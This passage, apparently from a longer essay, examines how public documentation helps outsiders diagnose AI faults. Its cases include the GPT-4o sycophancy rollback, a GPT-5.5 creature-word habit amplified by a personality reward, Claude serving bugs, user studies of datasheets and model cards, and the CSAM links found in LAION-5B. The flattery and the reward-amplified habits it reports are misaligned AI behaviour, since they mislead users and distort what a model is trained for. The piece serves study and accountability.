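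OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment" and writes that each change "may have played a part". It says user ratings "likely" amplified the shift. It also says memory makes flattery worse in some cases, but it has no evidence that this happens broadly. The report doesn't mention retraining the model without the thumbs-up reward, which is the obvious way to measure how much that reward contributed.

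Outsiders can't run that experiment because they don't have the weights, the reward signals or the users' ratings, and OpenAI withdrew the flattering version within days. They could test the general idea by adding user ratings to an open model's training, but that wouldn't show which of the changes mattered in GPT-4o.

OpenAI is more definite about how it came to release the update. The results of its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway, which it describes as "the wrong call". Kroll, who would rather see how designers made their decisions than read their code, would probably find this part of the report the most useful. Willison (2025), in a post also titled *Expanding on what we missed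 with sycophancy*, compares the report to a good postmortem of a service outage, after criticising OpenAI's first explanation as "relatively thin".

### A ban on goblins

Companies often fix a fault by adding a line to the system prompt, so a published prompt can reveal problems that the company has noticed. Platformer cites the writer Drew Breunig, who found many such "hotfixes" in Claude's 17,000-word prompt. Another hotfix appeared in April 2026 in the public files for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. One line of the instructions for GPT-5.5 began "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons", and allowed exceptions only where an animal or creature was clearly relevant. Gizmodo's *'Never Talk About Goblins'* points out that the instruction appeared twice.

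Readers could reasonably infer from the line that GPT-5.5 had been talking about goblins too much, but not why. People on X suggested that the human raters who help train the model liked goblins, or that the model had picked up programmers' slang for mysterious bugs from training on code. Arena, a site where people compare models, checked its traffic and confirmed that OpenAI's models had been using creature words more often. Arena doesn't use the Codex instructions, so this was good evidence that the habit came from the models themselves.

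*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* describes an attempt to test the theories by spending about an hour asking five GPT-5 models to name a creature beginning with G, choose a favourite word or discuss fantasy adventures. Without the Codex instructions, the fantasy question produced goblins in only two of 50 answers, and in none of the ten from GPT-5.5. The piece concludes that the evidence counts against training from human feedback as the cause, and leans towards the coding theory.

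Soon afterwards, OpenAI published an explanation that attributed the habit to a reward signal. The test had been too small and had used the wrong questions. If a model mentions goblins in 1% of its answers, a sample of ten answers has about a 90% chance of containing none. The model also used creatures as metaphors, often in conversations about something else, so asking directly about fantasy wasn't a good way to find the habit.

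### OpenAI's search for the cause

*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company had been investigating for months. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was too familiar. A safety researcher who had seen the model mention goblins a few times asked colleagues to include the word in a check of its verbal habits. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases didn't seem alarming at the time.

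The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked at where it occurred. "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose, accounted for only 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Its rate of goblin mentions per response was about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI considered the Nerdy system prompt, which asked for playful language, part of the explanation, but the habit had also grown from one model to the next.

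The company therefore examined the model's training. It used Codex to compare attempts at the same reinforcement learning tasks that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with attempts that didn't. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to the attempts with those words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. Staff had intended the reward to encourage a playful style, and goblins happened to be common in playful answers.

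This comparison doesn't quite show that the reward favoured the word itself, because attempts that mentioned goblins were probably more playful in other ways too. OpenAI could have checked by replacing "goblin" with a neutral word and rescoring the same answer, but it doesn't report doing so. It also doesn't report how much higher the attempts with goblins scored. Whether the reward favoured the word or the playfulness, the result would support OpenAI's broader account, since rewarding playful answers would also make goblins more common if those answers contained them.

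The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so OpenAI still had to explain why the model mentioned goblins without that prompt. It tracked mentions during training, with and without the prompt, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. OpenAI then searched the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing the two words. The search also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. OpenAI describes a loop in which a reward makes goblins more common, some of the model's answers become training examples, and those examples teach the model to mention goblins even more.

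OpenAI removed the Nerdy personality in March, dropped the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already begun training by then. It never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, which is further evidence that the prompt wasn't the main cause. OpenAI later added the Codex instruction as a patch.

This is a much better explanation than the one for GPT-4o, because OpenAI narrowed down the cause in stages and gave figures for several stages. It still lacks a retraining experiment like the one Murray and colleagues ran on Tülu 3. OpenAI changed the reward and the data for later training, but the report gives no before-and-after figures.

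Outsiders have tested part of the mechanism on open models. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned two small models to mention goblins under one of 15 system prompts, then checked how often they did so under the others. The habit spread widely when trained under some prompts, such as "You are a helpful assistant", but with others it stayed mostly confined to the training prompt. Across this and three other behaviours, a behaviour tended to spread further when the training prompt put the model in an internal state close to its default. The correlation between distance from the default state and how confined the behaviour remained was 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other.

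Zhao and colleagues had another result that may bear on OpenAI's loop. They measured the gap between the rate of goblin mentions under the training prompt and the average rate under other prompts. The gap was 63.5 points after training under that prompt, but 4.8 points if they had first trained the same habit with no system prompt. If large models behave similarly, putting goblin-filled answers into general fine-tuning data would make it easier for later Nerdy training to affect the model's other answers. However, Zhao and colleagues taught the habit through examples instead of a reward, and no outsider can repeat the test with OpenAI's models and data.

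The official documentation would not have helped much. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published six days before the goblin report, covers data and training in a few general paragraphs. They state that the data include public web pages, material from partners and information from users, and that reinforcement learning teaches the model to reason, but they don't mention personality rewards or the reuse of the model's own answers.

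### Three faults in serving Claude

In all these cases, people argued about the prompt, the training or both, but the software and machines that run a model can also make its answers worse. In August 2025, users began complaining about Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the trouble to three overlapping bugs.

One bug sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. At first it affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread traffic between servers, and two days later the share reached 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The system tended to keep sending each person to the same server, so some users had a much worse experience than others.

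From 25 August, another bug occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. People who wrote in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer.

The third bug was harder to find. To choose each token, the software ranks the possible tokens by probability, which requires combining results from many chips. Some steps stored the probabilities in 16 bits and others in 32, so they could produce different results for which token was most likely, and that token sometimes disappeared from the list. Anthropic had worked around this in December 2024. In August it fixed what it believed was the underlying problem and removed the workaround, which exposed a different fault in a shortcut for finding the top tokens. The shortcut sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Switching debugging tools on or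 off could also change whether it failed.

An outsider with Claude's entire training data and its current system prompt would have found nothing wrong. The same model also behaved differently depending on which company's service people used. The routing bug affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests through Amazon's service and less than 0.0004% through Google's. Two users could therefore send identical prompts through different services and correctly reach different conclusions about whether Claude had got worse.

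Anthropic had trouble diagnosing the decline too. Its tests didn't detect it, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. It couldn't reproduce the third bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution. Until the full report came out on 17 September, users had only short notices such as Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025). In the 12 September notice, Anthropic said it had identified the root causes but didn't describe them.

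### Which failures get a public explanation

Companies decide which failures to explain and how much detail to give. Anthropic says its explanation contains more technical detail than it normally shares. In all six incidents, users noticed the problem before the company published its explanation, so these cases can't show how often chatbots fail in ways that nobody spots. The most thorough account of training is about ChatGPT's goblins, a funny and mostly harmless failure. A company facing lawsuits over a more serious failure would have good reasons to publish less.

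Companies also have an interest in which cause they name. An unauthorised employee, some old code or a faulty server is less embarrassing than a badly trained model. The explanations may still be true, and OpenAI did blame its own training rewards in both of its reports. But users can't check Anthropic's assurance that it never lowers Claude's quality to cope with high demand.

Outsiders can check some of the published details. Anyone with access to a suitable Grok model can try the three lines that xAI blamed. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the goblin ban, so outsiders can count how often it mentions creatures with and without the ban. That would measure how well the ban works, but it wouldn't show whether the Nerdy reward caused the habit. To test that, they would need OpenAI's reward signals and training data, or at least checkpoints from before and after the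 Nerdy training.

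## Experiments on people who read datasheets and model cards

The people who studied Grok's prompts and ChatGPT's goblins already knew that something was wrong. Readers of a datasheet or model card usually don't, so the document's usefulness depends largely on whether it helps them notice a problem. A few researchers have tested this by giving people such documents or showing them how a model works. Most of these experiments predate 2025, and they mainly involve price models and image classifiers, not chatbots.

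The researchers measured four outcomes that are easy to confuse. A loan officer who reads the model card for her bank's classifier might trust the classifier more or less, understand it well enough to predict its scores, detect a fault such as its treatment of the well-paid nurse, or change a decision and give the nurse her loan. A card could easily produce one of these outcomes without the others, and more trust would be a bad result if the classifier turns people down for their clothes.

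### A jewellery chain and 171 faces

The best-known experiment on datasheets comes from Karen Boyd's doctoral dissertation, *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (2020). Boyd gave 23 people who worked with machine learning a fictional assignment for a chain of jewellery shops. The chain wanted software that would find faces in its camera footage, recognise repeat thieves and eventually flag suspicious behaviour. Participants had an average of 3.5 years' experience, and eight were students.

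Everyone received a description of the job and 171 photographs. Boyd had picked the photographs so that about 71% showed men and 89% showed white people, which could make the software less accurate for women and people who weren't white. Eleven participants, chosen at random, also received a datasheet. All the participants had about 25 minutes to decide whether and how to use the photographs, and they thought aloud as they worked. Boyd then interviewed them, starting with general questions and ending with a direct one about ethical or legal issues.

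| When they first mentioned an ethical problem | With datasheet | Without datasheet |
|---|---|---|
| While working, without a prompt | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the direct question | 1 | 3 |
| After the direct question | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

Of the people with a datasheet, 64% noticed a problem by themselves, compared with 33% of those without. But the groups were so small that, even if datasheets had no effect, random assignment would produce a gap at least this large in their favour about 15% of the time. The one person who never mentioned a problem had a datasheet but didn't read it.

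Boyd also stated some of the problems in the datasheet, writing that the photographs came from a website with mostly white, male users, and that the people pictured might not have agreed to publication. Four of the seven mentioned their first problem while reading the datasheet. But three of the six problems that people raised while reading it came up during passages on technical matters, such as how the sample was selected, so readers worked out some of the problems themselves.

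One participant joked through most of the datasheet that they didn't care, then read that nobody had analysed the effects on the people in the photographs and said, "Now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable." Another took the datasheet's existence as a sign that someone had already discussed the concerns, but then read it critically.

Boyd could learn much less about what people would do, because participants made too few decisions during the study for her to compare the groups. All four people who suggested looking for a different dataset had a datasheet, but the one person who considered stopping the project didn't. Many worried about privacy, but only two considered doing anything about it. People can evidently notice that a dataset is biased without knowing how to fix it. Two thought of darkening the skin in photographs of white people to make the data more diverse. One soon decided this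 was a bad idea, while the other started looking for ways to automate it.

All 12 people without a datasheet could name a problem by the end of the interview, some only after Boyd asked directly. Boyd suggests that organisations could ask their engineers about ethical issues. That would take much less work than writing a datasheet, but it wouldn't reveal where the photographs came from.

### Apartments with too many bathrooms

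A much larger set of experiments tested what happens when people can see exactly how a model works. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, recruited 3,800 people online to estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The simplest version of the model was

$$\text{price} = 350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + 1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - 260{,}000$$

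In the first experiment, one group saw this formula, with the numbers filled in for each apartment, and a second saw only the price it produced. Two more groups had a model with eight features, one with its formula and one without. The two models gave the same rounded prices for the ordinary apartments, so only the presentation differed. A fifth group had no model.

For each of 12 apartments, participants who were given a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. The last apartment was invented and had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model's formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, even in a one-bedroom apartment, so its prediction was 1,050,000 + 726,000 − 260,000, or $1,516,000.

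People who saw the short formula were clearly the best at predicting the model. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its advice no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model without its formula, even though they reported slightly more confidence in their model (a quarter of a point on a five-point scale). They would have done better to follow it more closely, since it was more accurate than they were on average.

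On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see a formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't. The published statistics imply a small difference, about a fifth of a standard deviation, or roughly $37,000 on a price of $1.5 million. A real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms had sold for $649,000, but the simple model priced it at $1.19 million. People who had any model estimated its sale price less accurately than people who had none.

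Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues then tried to find out why the formula made people worse at correcting the model. In the second experiment, they lowered prices to typical American levels, which made no difference. The effect there was about a third of a standard deviation. In the third, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and the disadvantage disappeared. In the fourth, it returned, except when a message warned people that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

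The researchers think the numbers in the formula distracted people from the apartment itself. Predicting the model's high price first could also have pulled people's own estimates upwards. But the fourth experiment left out that step and still found the effect, so distraction seems the better explanation.

Seeing the entire model, which is more than anyone can take in about a chatbot, made participants slightly worse at correcting a very large error. This counts against the idea that disclosure helps people catch mistakes, and it is a reason to be cautious about putting more technical detail on the screen while people are making decisions.

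These findings don't transfer directly to model cards or fully open language models. The short formula has three numbers, while a language model can have billions of weights, which nobody reads while using a chatbot. A model card also describes the model and can include warnings. An entry stating that the model overprices apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms would resemble the message that helped in the fourth experiment. But participants saw that message next to the apartment, and a warning they had read in a model card a month earlier might not help as much.

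The formula did help the researchers find faults. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues chose the strange apartments by noticing how much the model added for each bathroom. They were looking for its weak points and had plenty of time, whereas their participants were paid $1 to $2.50 to work through a series of apartments. The same information can probably help an auditor while hindering a user.

### Telling ordinary users about the training data

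Gebru's team designed datasheets for people who build machine-learning systems. Anik and Bunt (2021), in *Data-Centric Explanations*, turned the format into a set of questions and answers for ordinary users, covering how the data were collected, whom they represent, how they should be used and what problems they have. They used interviews with 17 people to improve the design. Nine of these people hadn't known that machine-learning systems could be unfair, and one reasoned that computers are accurate and therefore fair.

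In the main study, 27 people read explanations for four imaginary systems. The explanations for a bail system and a system that reads facial expressions contained obvious warning signs, such as small and unbalanced samples. Those for university admissions and speech recognition described fairly balanced data. People then rated each system:

| Measure (possible range) | Balanced data | Data with warning signs |
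|---|---|---|
| Trust (6–42) | 31 | 26.5 |
| Fairness (4–28) | 22.5 | 17.5 |
| Comfort with the system (1–7) | 5 | 4 |
| How well the explanation conveyed the data (1–7) | 6 | 6 |

These are medians, and the first three differences are statistically significant. The ratings were about the same whether or not people knew anything about machine learning. Anik and Bunt take the results as a sign that the explanations can affect trust and help people judge fairness.

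That may be right, but the design can't separate the effect of the data from the effect of the system. The warning signs in the data appeared only with the systems for bail decisions and facial expressions, and many people would trust a bail algorithm less than a speech recogniser whatever its training data. Every participant also saw an explanation for every system, so we can't tell how much they would have trusted the systems without one. The scores for understanding reflect only how well participants thought they understood.

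The interviews are more informative. Twenty-two of the 27 participants said the content of the explanations affected their trust. One of them had assumed that a clever algorithm prepared the data, and felt less confident after learning that paid online workers had done it. The other five said they trusted the systems more simply because an explanation existed. A company could exploit that reaction by publishing a datasheet and relying on most people not to read it closely. Anik and Bunt accept in a later position paper, *Understanding and Mitigating the Negative Consequences of Training Dataset Explanations* (2023), that such explanations can have negative effects as well as benefits.

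Information about who labelled the data, and how carefully, can also change how far people trust a system. *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?* (Chen and Sundar, 2023) tested this on 430 people with a prototype classifier. The experiment varied the quality of the labels, who had supplied them, and whether the classifier showed racial bias, showed none or gave no results. People who saw good labelling considered the training data more credible, and this raised their trust in the system. Chen and Sundar report that this benefit didn't hold when the system showed bias. According to a summary from Penn State, Sundar's university, some aspects of trust fell while others stayed high.

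On the whole that reaction is sensible, because biased results are better evidence that a system is biased than careful labels are that it is fair. But it is worrying if people's trust stays high after they have seen the system fail.

### White faces for happy, Black faces for unhappy

*Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025) tested whether lay users can detect a fault in the data themselves. Participants saw training pictures for a system that recognises emotions. In one version, every happy face was white and every unhappy face was Black, and most people did not notice the pattern, according to Penn State. They relied on the system's performance to judge whether it was biased. Black participants were the exception, and considered the system more biased when all the unhappy faces were Black.

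This seems to conflict with Anik and Bunt's interviews, in which 12 of the 27 participants said that the demographic information gave them a clear picture of possible biases. But those participants had bar charts that made an imbalance obvious, and nobody tested what they had missed. A chart of overall demographics might not have helped with the faces. If there were as many happy pictures as unhappy ones, the chart would show half white people and half Black people, which looks fair. The bank's loan records have the same kind of fault, because income and suits always go together in them. A datasheet would reveal this only if it showed how the features are combined, which its author would have to think of checking.

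People who judge a system by its performance see only a few results, often only their own. A person turned down for a loan can't tell from that one decision whether the classifier is biased. The tables of results by group in a model card could provide the missing evidence, if the developer included the right groups.

Disclosure can be useful even when it lowers trust. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites a study in which detailed notices about the use of AI in news articles made readers trust the articles less but check the sources more.

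### A short card against a full report

Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues designed a short card on the risks and benefits of an AI system and compared it with a full report covering the same material (*Impact Assessment Card*, 2025). Their experiment, one of the larger recent ones on documentation, had 235 participants in the United States: 65 software developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public chosen to resemble the population.

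Each person received a card for one supermarket system and a report for another. One system would recognise customers' faces at the checkout, and the other would read number plates in the car park. For each system, participants wrote an email supporting or opposing it. Two of the researchers scored the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used.

| Group | Mark with card | Mark with report | Time with card | Time with report |
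|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 3.53 | 2.17 | 6 min 5 s | 7 min 40 s |
| Compliance experts | 3.59 | 2.31 | 7 min 24 s | 9 min 55 s |
| Public | 2.92 | 1.91 | 5 min 26 s | 6 min 34 s |

Across all three groups, the average mark was 3.33 with the card and 2.12 with the report. This is a big effect for a change of format, and it applied to experts as much as to everyone else. It suggests that publishing a long report may not be enough to help readers understand a system.

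However, the marks don't show that people made better decisions. A good email had to be specific, make a clear recommendation and discuss matters such as risks, data, benefits and safeguards. The card covers these topics under separate headings, so it was almost an outline for a good email. Participants could support or oppose the system, and neither answer counted as correct, so a well-argued email in favour of a terrible system could get full marks. Some participants also found the card too simple, and one developer worried that something might be missing from it.

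Bogucka and colleagues describe an earlier study by Bracamonte's team in which non-experts compared short and long model cards. People found the long cards harder to understand, but the short ones slightly reduced their trust in the AI. A company that wanted trust might therefore choose a long card even though readers would find it harder to understand.

### How practitioners read and write model cards

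Other researchers have asked people in the industry what they want from these documents. In 2022, Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, surveyed eight people, including two machine-learning engineers, a lawyer and an executive assistant. Hugging Face's *User Studies* reports that three wanted to know what task a model was for, two asked about its training, and two wanted instructions for using it. When they ranked the sections of a model card in reading order, the one on bias, risks and limitations came second. They found the sections on limitations and suitable uses the hardest to write.

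Eight people are too few to establish how others read model cards. Hugging Face also notes that people said they read the sections in nearly the same order as the survey question listed them, so they may have been following the list.

The company responded by offering writers ready-made text for the section on bias and risks, based on the cards of popular models of the same type. This makes a card easier to finish, but general text about a type of model tells readers little about the specific model. When a card doesn't mention a problem, readers also can't tell whether the developer looked and found nothing, never looked, or decided to leave it out. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) cites interviews in which developers were selective about which ethical issues they documented.

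Practitioners disagree about how much interactive model cards help. Most people in Hugging Face's survey found an interactive model card overwhelming, although a few really liked it. According to *MetaGAI* (2026), Crisan and colleagues found in 2022 that interactive cards help users understand a model's behaviour better. Both findings could be true. Trying a model on their own examples should help readers with the time and interest, but those who want a quick answer may just see clutter.

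Few practitioners seem to look for causes in the training data. The people interviewed for *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations* (2023) mostly didn't know about tools that trace outputs to training examples, and so didn't use them. End users were open to explanations based on training data but didn't necessarily prioritise them. OlmoTrace has since made one kind of tracing much easier to try, so people may know more about it now.

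More recently, *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (2025) tested a new format for language models on 23 developers and academics who had experience with them. The researchers designed the study as a pilot to find out whether the format was usable, comparable and practical to maintain, and they call the findings preliminary. Even good results on those points wouldn't show that readers catch more faults.

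*MetaGAI* is a benchmark for testing how well language models write model cards and data cards. Gebru and colleagues opposed automating datasheets in this way. Automation could fill in many missing sections, but it can't supply facts that nobody recorded. The participants in Boyd's experiment who worried about consent were reacting to a statement about how the photographs had been collected. A language model could write that statement only if someone had given it that information.

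### What small samples and artificial tasks can support

Boyd's experiment shows that some engineers do read datasheets and that a datasheet can change what they notice. Her recordings also show how this happens, line by line, which a survey of thousands wouldn't. But the experiment was too small to show how often it happens. To have an 80% chance of confirming a gap as big as the one she found, she would have needed about 40 people in each group, and more if the true gap is smaller. She also ran and coded the sessions herself, and could see who had a datasheet. The sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when race and policing were on many people's minds.

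The larger experiments have enough participants to detect modest effects, but their tasks have few consequences. A person pricing imaginary apartments for a small fixed payment may give up sooner than a bank employee whose job depends on the answer, though the employee may also face pressure from a manager who wants the system approved.

People probably read documentation less often at work than they did in these studies. Ten of Boyd's 11 participants opened the datasheet, but she had given it to them with the task and was recording their screens. Bogucka and colleagues told people to read the card or report and write about it. An engineer at work can download a dataset without opening its datasheet.

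The faults were also unusually easy to document, because the researchers had created or chosen them. Boyd selected the unbalanced photographs and wrote a datasheet describing the imbalance. People who document a real system may not know about its faults. Ai2, for example, probably couldn't have warned readers about Tülu 3's false denials before Murray and colleagues found them by testing the model. Participants in Boyd's and Bogucka's experiments had no finished system to test, so the results can't show whether documentation makes such testing easier.

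## What changed after model cards and datasheets were published

Outside experiments like Boyd's and Bogucka's, researchers have mostly used Hugging Face to study the effects of datasheets and model cards, because it hosts models, datasets and their documents, and counts downloads. Its records show fairly well what developers write, but not how readers use it. The clearest changes came elsewhere, when outsiders searched a public dataset and when they tested commercial products.

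### What 32,111 model cards contain

Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, collected the cards of all the models on the site on 1 October 2022. Of 74,970 models, 32,111 had a card, or about 43%, and those models received 90.5% of the downloads. The team then used keywords to detect which of the usual sections each card contained:

| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
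|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers seem to document the information they already have. Training settings are in the code, but finding a model's limitations takes extra work. Even the 2% figure for environmental impact overstates developers' effort, since training software filled in 542 of those 639 sections automatically. Over time, sections on training and environmental impact became more common, while the others became less common.

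Even a completed section can lack what a reader needs. Only about a third of the training sections, or roughly a quarter of all cards, discussed the training data. The evaluation sections tended to give one score for a whole test set, without the breakdown by group that Mitchell and colleagues had asked for. Among the top 100 cards, 89.2% of the limitations sections included a disclaimer, such as "not intended for production". Such disclaimers may protect the developer, but they don't identify which inputs the model gets wrong.

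### Adding cards to 42 models

Developers of popular models could have more time to write cards, which would explain the link between cards and downloads. Liang and colleagues therefore added cards to some models themselves and tracked the downloads.

They chose 42 models from the 5,000 most downloaded, all created in 2021 or 2022, with either no card or one of at most 100 words. One of the authors, a Hugging Face employee, wrote a detailed card for each. The new cards averaged about 600 words and took 40 minutes apiece. For comparison, the team randomly picked 92 models that met the same conditions and left them alone. They compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, scaled to each model's earlier downloads so that the most popular ones wouldn't dominate. The estimated effect is

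$$\text{effect} = \text{change with a new card} - \text{change without one}$$

The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a slow week for the whole site. The team uploaded the cards in two batches:

| Week of upload | Models with new cards | Change in their downloads (95% interval) | Change in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 November 2022 | 26 | +2.2% (−1.5% to +5.9%) | +2.4% |
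| 14 November 2022 | 16 | +29.0% (+10.6% to +47.5%) | No significant change |

In the smaller batch, the difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.01). In the larger batch, the models with new cards did no better than those without. Liang and colleagues summarise this as a moderate increase, which overstates an effect that appeared in only one batch.

The team suggests that Thanksgiving may have hidden the effect in the first batch. But Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads, and downloads of the comparison models were counted over the same holiday. With only 16 models, a few lucky events, such as a mention in a popular tutorial, could account for much of the 29%. The team also doesn't report choosing at random which models got a card.

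The journal version appeared in July 2024 as *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI*. Its abstract is nearly the same as the preprint's but no longer mentions the experiment, so the experiment was no longer presented as a main finding. Abstracts are short, and the omission doesn't prove that anyone lost faith in the result.

### What a download measures

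Even a reliable rise in downloads would show only that more people or programs had fetched a model. Downloads can include automatic requests from scripts and applications, as Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning From the Best*. Those requests don't show that anyone read the card. A new card may also make a model easier to find in a search. And a good card should sometimes reduce downloads. If the bank published its classifier with a note that it rejects well-paid people who don't wear suits, other banks ought not to download it, and the card would look like a failure in a study that counted downloads.

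Wu's team used data from February 2026 to compare the most popular tenth of 66,909 models with the least popular four fifths. When models were ranked by downloads, the popular group's cards had a median length of 451 words, against 234 for the other group. The groups overlapped so much that a randomly chosen popular model had a longer card than a randomly chosen less popular one only about 65% of the time. The team measured the length and layout of cards, not whether they discussed limitations. They don't claim that longer cards make models popular, and they took little account of how well known the developers were.

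Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025), in *Model Hubs and Beyond*, came closer to testing whether documentation helps people find better models. They took the 500 most downloaded models for judging whether a text is positive, negative or neutral. Four people checked 39 items in every card, and the team ran the models on tweets, product reviews and financial text. The completeness of a card correlated at 0.62 with the model's download ranking but at most 0.23 with its test scores, so it was a better sign of a model's popularity than of its performance.

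About 96% of the cards had nothing on bias, risks or limitations. For 23% of the models, the outputs had names like "Label0", with no explanation of which label meant positive.

Kadasi and colleagues also report that 88% of the developers who published scores overstated them, but their evidence doesn't support this. Few of the cards named the test data, so the team compared each published score with the model's score on other datasets. Models often do worse on unfamiliar text, so a lower score there doesn't show that the published one was overstated. One of their examples of a popular model that performs badly is a German model that ranks 12th by downloads and 266th on a set of English tweets. Users could tell from its name that it was unsuitable for English text, which is modest evidence that documentation helps.

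None of these studies follows a person from reading a card to making a decision. A search for field studies from 2025 and 2026 found none that measured whether documentation changed which models people chose, how often people misused them, how fairly the models treated people, or whether developers fixed faults. *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (2026) instead relates the reusability of models to how closely their cards follow a template. Hugging Face could run a more useful experiment by adding a warning to a random half of the cards for models with a known fault and counting how many users switch to another model.

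### Dataset cards and a predicted loss of downloads

Research on dataset cards, Hugging Face's version of datasheets, has the same weakness. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) examined all 24,065 datasets on the site in March 2023. Only 30.9% had a card containing any text, but those datasets received 95.0% of the downloads. Among datasets with cards, 86% of the 100 most downloaded had all five recommended sections, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads. In the cards for those top 100 datasets, the section on social impact, bias and other limitations made up 2.1% of the text.

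These figures are observational and fit several explanations. Good cards may attract users, popular datasets may attract people willing to write cards, or large organisations may produce both good cards and popular datasets. 82 datasets received 80% of all downloads, so the 95.0% figure depends heavily on whether a few dozen famous datasets have cards.

Yang and colleagues trained a language model to predict a dataset's download rank, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the text of its card. They then took 567 cards with a section on how to use the data, deleted that section and ran the predictions again. The average prediction fell from 0.3917 to 0.3732. Yang and colleagues describe this as a "decrease of 1.85% in downloads", but the 0.0185 is a drop in predicted rank. They didn't change any real pages, so the result doesn't show that documentation affects downloads. The 567 cards also came from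 only 52 uploaders, and the model may have learned to recognise the habits of a few successful ones. They suggest a randomised trial as the next step, which would be a much better test.

### The datasheet for LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a public index of 5.8 billion links to images, each with a caption. LAION, a nonprofit, released it in 2022 so that researchers outside a few large companies could study image models. *LAION-5B*, the paper, includes a datasheet with 59 questions.

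LAION's answers are unusually frank. LAION warns that the dataset contains sexually explicit, racist and abusive material and that its safety labels are imperfect. It also warns against using the dataset as it stands to build a product, which would be "neither safe nor responsible". But elsewhere in the same appendix, LAION says the labels give confidence that a model trained on the data "will not result in unexpectedly unsafe images".

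The datasheet never mentions images of child sexual abuse. LAION knew they were a risk, because it had described filters for them in an August 2021 announcement, as LAION (2023) later pointed out.

The warning didn't keep the data out of products. Developers used parts of LAION-5B to train Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator associated with Stability AI, one of the two sponsors named in the datasheet. They may have filtered the data first, which would be consistent with the warning's wording.

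Google decided in 2022 not to release its image generator Imagen because an audit of the LAION dataset it was built on found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes, according to O'Brien and Hadero (2023), in *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures*.

### How outsiders found illegal images

In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that LAION-5B contained links to images of child sexual abuse. Thiel relied mainly on hashes, short codes computed from an image. Child-protection organisations keep lists of hashes for known illegal images. An ordinary hash matches only an identical file, but Microsoft's PhotoDNA can also match a slightly altered copy. Thiel found further candidates by looking for images similar to the known ones and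 by using classifiers. According to the Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers didn't look at the abuse images themselves, and a Canadian child-protection centre confirmed the matches where it could.

The search found more than 3,200 suspected images, and 1,008 live links were confirmed, or about one in 5.8 million. As with the 250 poisoned documents, public access helped because the investigator already knew what to look for.

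LAION withdrew its datasets on 19 December, the day before Stanford's report came out. It later complained that it had learned of the problem from Bloomberg, although Stanford had known for weeks or months, and that it could have acted sooner with earlier notice. The complaint seems reasonable, because publicising a fault in an open dataset can also help people who want to exploit it.

The replacement, Re-LAION-5B, came out on 30 August 2024. LAION (2024) explains that it compared image hashes, which it had computed in 2023 to guard against tampering, with lists from Thiel and two child-protection organisations. It removed 2,236 matching links without opening any of them. It released two versions, one excluding about 65 million links that its filters flagged as suspicious and the other excluding 176 million, including most adult content. Researchers have to apply for access to either.

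LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead. It is an upper bound only for images that somebody had already identified, since a list of known images can't be used to find unknown ones.

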